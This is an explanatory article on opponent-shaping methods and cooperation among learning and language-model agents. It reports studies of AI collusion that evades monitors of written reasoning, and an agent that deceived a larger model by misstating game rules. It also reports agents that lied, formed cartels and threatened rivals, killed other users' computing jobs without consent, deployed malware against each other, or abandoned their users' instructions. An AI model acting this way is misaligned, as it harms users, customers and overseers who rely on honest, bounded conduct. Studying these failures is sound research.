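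| The agent's past | Effect of its action on the other agent | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Helps | Makes the action more likely |
| Good | Hurts | Makes the action less likely |
| Bad | Helps | Makes the action less likely |
| Bad | Hurts | Makes the action more likely |

The last row shows retaliation. Advantage Alignment gives the other agent's interests a positive weight only while things are going well for the agent itself, and a negative weight after things have gone badly. This makes it different from a method that makes agents care about each other.

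Duque and colleagues prove that earlier methods contain the same mechanism. LOQA's shaping term is identical except that it multiplies each past advantage by one minus the probability the softmax model gave to the opponent's action then, so actions the model predicted with near certainty contribute less to learning. The match with LOLA is less close, because the proof requires a special parameterisation of the policies and LOLA's term pairs the two agents' advantages at different times, but the term is still a sum of products of their advantages. This shared mechanism helps explain why methods with such different derivations all produce something like tit-for-tat.

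The simplification also lets developers add the method to PPO, a widely used algorithm, by replacing the usual advantage with A\* and changing nothing else. With more than two agents, A2(t) becomes the sum of all the other agents' advantages. In their code, Duque and colleagues weight all past advantages equally and divide the total by 1 + t, which they say works better than the discounting in the formula.

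### Tests on larger games

Averaged over ten training runs, the policy that Advantage Alignment learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma resembled tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment did about as well as LOQA.

Duque and colleagues next tried a simplified Negotiation Game in which two agents bid between 0 and 5 for items. An agent receives a share of each item equal to its bid divided by the sum of the bids or by 5, whichever is larger. Suppose there are two items, and each agent values a different one at 5 and the other at 1. If both agents bid 5 for everything, each gets 3. If both bid 5 for their preferred item and 1 for the other, each gets about 4.33. If one agent bids 5 for everything while its partner still bids 5 and 1, the first gets about 4.67 and the partner gets about 2.67.

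Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents with summed rewards did well with each other, but the ordinary ones exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted a constant defector. However, agents have little incentive to defect in this game, since defecting raises an agent's payoff by about 0.33 and lowers its partner's by 1.67. Training was also unstable, so Duque and colleagues selected the version of each agent that had earned the highest return during training instead of the last one. They also made the agents' values public, because Advantage Alignment uses the opponent's value estimates, which would otherwise have given it an unfair edge over PPO.

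Commons Harvest is a much harder test. Seven agents eat apples from six bushes, and each agent sees only a small window of pixels around itself. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so a bush that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents can also zap one another. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the commons with two exploiters. Scores were scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an exploiter baseline gets 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best baseline. This result comes from the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't show how reliably the method performs this well.

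The winning agents, trained with β = 1, each guarded a bush, zapped anyone who came near and ate with moderate restraint. With β = 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate as fast as they could. With β = 2, most runs produced agents that moved between bushes and left some apples on each. These agents had the highest collective return when playing with copies of themselves but did poorly against exploiters. A developer therefore needs some idea of which other agents theirs will meet when choosing β.

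Lee and colleagues point out that LOQA and Advantage Alignment still need information about the opponent at every policy update. Advantage Alignment uses each opponent's rewards to train an estimate of that opponent's returns, and a rival company is unlikely to reveal those rewards. Duque and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests by training agents against copies of themselves and fixing their policies before they meet any other agents, much as Cooijmans and colleagues proposed for MeVa.

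### What the equilibrium theorem does and does not guarantee

Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment, unlike LOLA and MeVa, preserves the Nash equilibria of the original game. In equilibrium, every action an agent actually takes is worth the same to it, so its advantages are zero. The shaping term then vanishes, and the method doesn't push the agents away from the equilibrium.

But mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If both agents always defect, each gets −2 every round, which equals its average, so the advantages in the formula are zero. The theorem therefore applies to mutual defection as much as to mutual tit-for-tat, and it does not guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate.

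The formula does help agents that are near mutual defection but not exactly at it. Suppose two agents almost always defect, and one cooperates by chance, losing 1 while the other gains 2. The first agent's past is neutral, so the shaping term is zero and learning discourages the move. But the second agent now has a good past. If it also happens to cooperate in the next round, A\* with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = +2.24, and learning strongly reinforces its reply. Cooperation can start this way, but the agents have to explore enough for one to cooperate by chance right after the other does.

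Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, a later paper without Cooijmans, argue that the method systematically favours the socially better equilibria. Their claim is compatible with the theorem because it concerns which equilibrium agents approach while still learning. In a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, the method produced more total wealth than PPO, with or without rewards for sustainable investment. The simulation's default settings created little of a social dilemma, so they first made spending on mitigation 70 times as effective. The result applies to this altered simulation and is not a forecast for climate policy.

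### Cooperation at someone else's expense

The shaping term contains only the advantages of the agents in the game. This does no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where nobody else is affected. But two sellers who compete on price face the same incentives. Both earn more if both keep prices high, and each can gain by undercutting the other. If they cooperate, they are fixing prices, and their customers pay more. The formula would include customers only if a developer modelled them as agents too.

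Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that agents can learn to cooperate even without opponent shaping. They note that reinforcement learning researchers usually want agents to cooperate, while economists studying sellers see the same behaviour as illegal collusion. Juan Duque and Gauthier Gidel worked on both this paper and Advantage Alignment.

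Their agents use Q-learning and share one set of estimates. Both start by always defecting, but with optimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn. As they keep defecting, their estimate for defection falls until cooperating after mutual defection looks better. Because they share estimates, both then switch at the same time. For a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, until defecting after mutual cooperation no longer looks worthwhile. They end up with a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. If one deviates, both defect for a round and then return to cooperation.

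Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate and little enough random exploration, the agents reach a cooperative policy with high probability. The proof depends on self-play, since two independent learners may not change policy at the same time. In earlier simulations without self-play, agents still learned to cooperate most of the time. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) extends the theory to pricing games with any number of firms. It gives conditions under which prices above the competitive level persist, and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge.

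Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only when several local competitors used it, as one would expect if the programs had learned to collude. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, and real competitors differ more. LOQA and Advantage Alignment agents do much of their training in self-play, so their cooperation may also depend on having similar partners.

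Such collusion is hard to detect because sellers need not discuss it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models as competing sellers and concluded that monitoring their written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, therefore audited agents' actions as well as their messages. They gave teams of language-model agents joint tasks such as transferring hospital patients, opened a private channel between two of the agents, and measured whether those two gained relative to the rest of the team.

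Without any instruction to collude, the pair gained with 11 of the 19 models tested, but the messages looked clearly more collusive with only 2. Eleven of 19 is close to what chance would produce, so this is weak evidence that models collude spontaneously. The more useful finding is that actions and messages often did not match, and some agents wrote plans to collude but did not act on them.

Advantage Alignment agents in the original experiments exchange no messages, so an auditor could judge them only by their actions. Nakamura and colleagues can measure harm because each of their tasks has an explicit shared objective. In a market, an auditor would instead need to estimate the competitive price and test whether the agents punish a seller that cuts its price. That test alone could not establish wrongdoing, because these agents also punish defection to sustain the kind of cooperation their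 designers want.

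## From small games to language-model agents

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues saw no real transfer of opponent shaping to agents built on large language models. Two groups tested it on such agents later that year. In October, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduced ShapeLLM, a method with which one language model learned to steer another. In November, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adapted Advantage Alignment to language models. Three of its six authors, Aghajohari, Duque and Courville, had developed Advantage Alignment with Cooijmans, who did not co-author the November paper.

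### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

The small networks in earlier experiments started from random policies. A language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness and trust, and its developers have usually trained it to be agreeable, so it might cooperate without any special method.

Piche and colleagues tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of four to eight billion parameters. Each model played against copies of itself and learned from its own reward through GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts. The three two-player games included the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves relabelled A and B so that a model could not simply recall the game, and Split No-Comm, which resembles the earlier Negotiation Game. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls, and both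 know what each item is worth to the other.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. In each round, the agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Neither knows its own coin value until it learns the other's hand. Each agent sends one free-form message, then both simultaneously state how many coins they want. If they request more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both see the hands and requests before the next round, which exposes any lie.

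If both agents ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the agent that values the coins less asks for nothing, the other gets all ten, worth 100. Over time, each agent is the one that values the coins more about half the time, so each averages 50.

Every model became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' payoffs started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

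An agent gains very little by being greedy in Trust-and-Split. A greedy agent averaged 50.6 against a cooperative one, hardly more than the 49.9 that two cooperative agents each earned, while its partner's reward fell to 17.5. This small gain makes the collapse under ordinary training more striking. It also makes the game a fairly easy test for a method that teaches cooperation, because an agent with a losing hand gives up only 5 points when it concedes coins that are worth 50 to its partner.

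### Advantage Alignment in a language model

Advantage Alignment needs good estimates of both agents' advantages. Smaller agents get them from an extra network that predicts returns, but such networks have often been unstable in language-model training. GRPO instead samples several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In a game of many turns, every reply creates a new prompt, and sampling several replies to each one soon takes too much compute.

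Piche and colleagues therefore play the whole game several times with the same random seed, so the hands or item values are identical in every copy. The estimated advantage in copy k at time t is

A(k, t) ≈ G(k, t) − the average of G(m, t) over the other copies m,

where G is the discounted return from time t onwards. Luck that all the copies share cancels out, which leaves differences that come from the agents' choices.

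They also keep a buffer of past agents, similar to LOQA's. On average, the agent plays half of its training games against an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. Storing many versions takes little space because training changes only a small set of added weights.

The table gives the average rewards per round for Qwen-2.5-7B over eight training runs, with the first-named agent's reward first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they have to converse, so the defectors are models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the cooperators are models trained to maximize the sum of both agents' rewards.

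| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantage Alignment with itself** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment with a cooperator** | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment with a defector** | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| **Cooperator with a defector** | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Defector with itself** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Advantage Alignment's score of 109.8 in Split No-Comm is about 86% of the maximum. Greedy play already gets about 65%, so Advantage Alignment captured about 60% of the possible improvement over greedy play. Its share in Trust-and-Split was similar.

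In each of these two games, the average includes two runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play. If those runs earned exactly the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, close to the maximum in both. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words during play drifted away from those used in training, and its replies often stopped following the required format, so at least part of the problem is technical instability. A developer could spot a failed run by having the agent play a copy of itself.

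The failed runs also affect how to read the results against unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment earned 134.0 and the cooperator earned 102.7. If the two failed runs behaved like the fixed defector, the other six still earned about 131 to the cooperator's 114, so even the successfully trained agents took some advantage of a partner that never retaliates. In Trust-and-Split, the same calculation gives the other six about 43 to the cooperator's 44, so the failed runs could account for the whole gap between the two players.

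Piche and colleagues then removed one component at a time, running each variant three times. Without the alignment term, agents turned greedy in every run, even with the buffer of past agents. Without the buffer, agents became greedy in Split No-Comm (82.7) but still cooperated in Trust-and-Split (42.1). Without the grouped games, agents cooperated in Split No-Comm (108.3) but not in Trust-and-Split (27.0), where private hands and free conversation make returns much noisier. An untrained model instructed to play tit-for-tat played something like it in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

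The method did not transfer easily to another model. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs diverged and the output became malformed. They did not retune the settings, so Olmo3 might still learn with different ones. Even for Qwen, they chose a different weight β for the alignment term in each game, from 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β is too large, an agent can undermine the method by making its own advantages negative to increase the alignment term.

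Training also uses the other agent's rewards, as in the original method. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having an agent estimate what an outcome would be worth to it if the two players swapped places. The agent learns a cooperative policy by adding this value to its own and a punishing policy by subtracting it, then switches between them depending on how the other player behaves. Once trained and frozen, such an agent taught ordinary learners to cooperate. The swap makes sense only if both players have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same way, which a buyer and a seller do not. Morri and colleagues tested the method only in small two-player games, without language models.

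### Training an agent to exploit a fixed model

A deployed model may meet an agent that someone has trained specifically to beat it. Piche and colleagues simulated this in Trust-and-Split by using ordinary reinforcement learning to train a Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit the larger model. One tactic was to misstate the rules by claiming, when it held scissors against rock, that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in the published example it worked through the arithmetic without checking the claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended in similar exploitation.

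When the fixed opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner could not exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. This is the best evidence that reciprocity carries over to language models, because the learner was free to search for a better strategy than cooperation. But the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is uneven, because the Advantage Alignment agent had trained on Trust-and-Split for hundreds of steps, while GPT-OSS-120B had no such training and ran with low reasoning effort. A more informative test would use a game that neither fixed agent had trained on.

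### ShapeLLM

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without being exploitable. ShapeLLM tested whether a language model can influence another model's learning at all, whether the effect is beneficial or harmful. Both agents in ShapeLLM use the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and choose each move by producing a single token.

Each training trial consists of five consecutive games of 20 rounds. The opponent, a naive learner, updates its weights after every game. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial and maximises its total reward over all five games. Its prompt contains the moves from the last round and a running count of each outcome. This text replaces the special memory that earlier shapers needed. Giving a naive learner a similar summary did not make it an effective shaper.

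After training in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and its opponent averaged 0.10. Mutual defection would have given each 1. The shaper first cut back its own cooperation, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. It scored at least 3.95 whether its opponent started by cooperating about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. In Chicken, it earned 2.98 to the opponent's 1.01. In Matching Pennies, it won nearly every round (0.99 to −0.99).

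The shaper also led its opponent to better outcomes in Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each settle for a hare alone. Two naive learners settled for hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. But the same outcome is best for both hunters, so the shaper had no reason to exploit its opponent. To get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers had to change the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. When they instead rewarded it with the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate while its opponent defected.

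The difference between these results and those for Advantage Alignment fits what Meulemans and colleagues found in smaller agents. The ShapeLLM shaper trained only against naive learners and learned to exploit them, while Advantage Alignment agents trained against copies of themselves that could retaliate.

### How the tests differ from deployment

People have begun to delegate purchases, bookings and shared software projects to agents, and the conditions there differ from these experiments in several ways.

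| | Advantage Alignment tests | ShapeLLM tests | Agents for separate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of agents** | Two | Two | Often more |
| **Partners** | The same for 10 rounds | The same for 100 rounds | May meet only once |
| **Payoffs** | Public, or clear after each round | Stated in the prompt | Often private |
| **The other agent** | Mostly a copy | A learner using the same base model | Possibly a rival firm's model |
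| **How agents adapt** | Weight updates in training | Weight updates between games | Mostly within a conversation |

In a two-player game, an agent knows whom to punish for a defection, while in a larger group the punishment may also hit players who cooperated. Morri and colleagues give this as a reason for studying two-player games. Duque and colleagues have applied Advantage Alignment to larger groups, as in Commons Harvest, but not with language models.

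Changing partners is a more serious difference, because it removes the future rewards that make reciprocity worthwhile. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas under several sets of rules. On their scale, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 in a single round and 0.59 with a repeated partner. When partners changed every round but each agent could see its new partner's record, the average was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when the agents could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. This extra information should in theory help an agent distinguish an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment, but the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

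Mediators and contracts worked better. The average rose to 0.70 when agents could hand their decision to a mediator with a publicly known rule, and to 0.80 when they could sign contracts with payments that depended on their actions. Both provide commitment, which Dafoe and colleagues listed among the capabilities cooperation needs, and neither requires agents to learn reciprocity. But somebody has to run the mediator or enforce the contract. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced weaker ones, and the score with repeated partners rose to 0.99. Competition between models can therefore favour cooperation, provided the same agents keep meeting.

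A known final round creates a similar problem. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told models they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. An evaluator who looked only at the early rounds would have missed this difference.

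Affonso's main finding is that cooperation rates differed widely across 25 models from seven developers, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The exact ratio between these two means little because they faced different sets of opponents, with Opus 4.6 playing only fixed strategies. Changes within one developer's products matter more for deployment, because the next version of a partner may behave quite differently from the one an agent has learned to work with. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

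Testing a model only with copies of itself can hide failures to cooperate with other models. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When any of them played an 8-billion-parameter model that tended to defect, both ended up defecting. The larger model's retaliation protected it from exploitation but did not restore cooperation. Asking the models to reason step by step weakened both patterns.

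Copies of the same model can also fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. Training against past versions, as Piche and colleagues do, adds some variety, but much less than training against models from several companies would.

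The last difference is in how agents adapt. ShapeLLM works on an opponent that updates its weights between games, so it mainly threatens systems that keep training on their interactions. Most deployed models adapt to a partner only through the text in their context. Weis and colleagues expect their results on extortion and cooperation to extend to large language models, but their agents were small sequence models playing 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The GPT-OSS-120B experiment shows that a model with fixed weights can be vulnerable too, because only the attacker needs to learn.

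Developers' multi-agent training looks different from any of these experiments. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the only such training publicly known has subagents take orders from an orchestrator. Anderson worries that this teaches agents to defer to a group too readily, but also that teaching them to resist exploitation can cause conflict. After Anthropic introduced training to resist exploitation, along with business-specific training, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Piche and colleagues measured resistance to exploitation by payoffs in the games they trained on, which would not reveal such side effects in other settings.

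### When every user has a separate agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied settings closer to deployment. Their agents shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In 77 scenarios, the researchers compared a single coordinator that served everyone against teams in which each user had a separate agent. They tested up to five models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without training them for the tasks.

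Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Without messages, they achieved 7%. In group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did. Part of this gap arises because the coordinator receives every user's request directly, while the team has to pass the information around.

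These failures mostly have different causes from those in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context only 47% to 67% of the time when it committed to the order. Hammond and colleagues would class these failures as conflict because the users have different goals, yet much of the damage looks like miscoordination, and punishing an agent would not help if it had not yet read the request.

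Simple changes to the system often helped. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Such fixes require authority over the platform or all the agents, which independent users may not have.

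Some behaviour resembled the exploitation in the smaller games. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled down other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total score, so anyone looking only at the total would miss the harm, as with MeVa and the naive learner.

Open conflict appeared when the agents' goals were incompatible. Anthropic told each of three copies of a model to convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents locked one another out and deployed increasingly aggressive malware. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had shut out the others. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents proposed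 a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one, the two losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.
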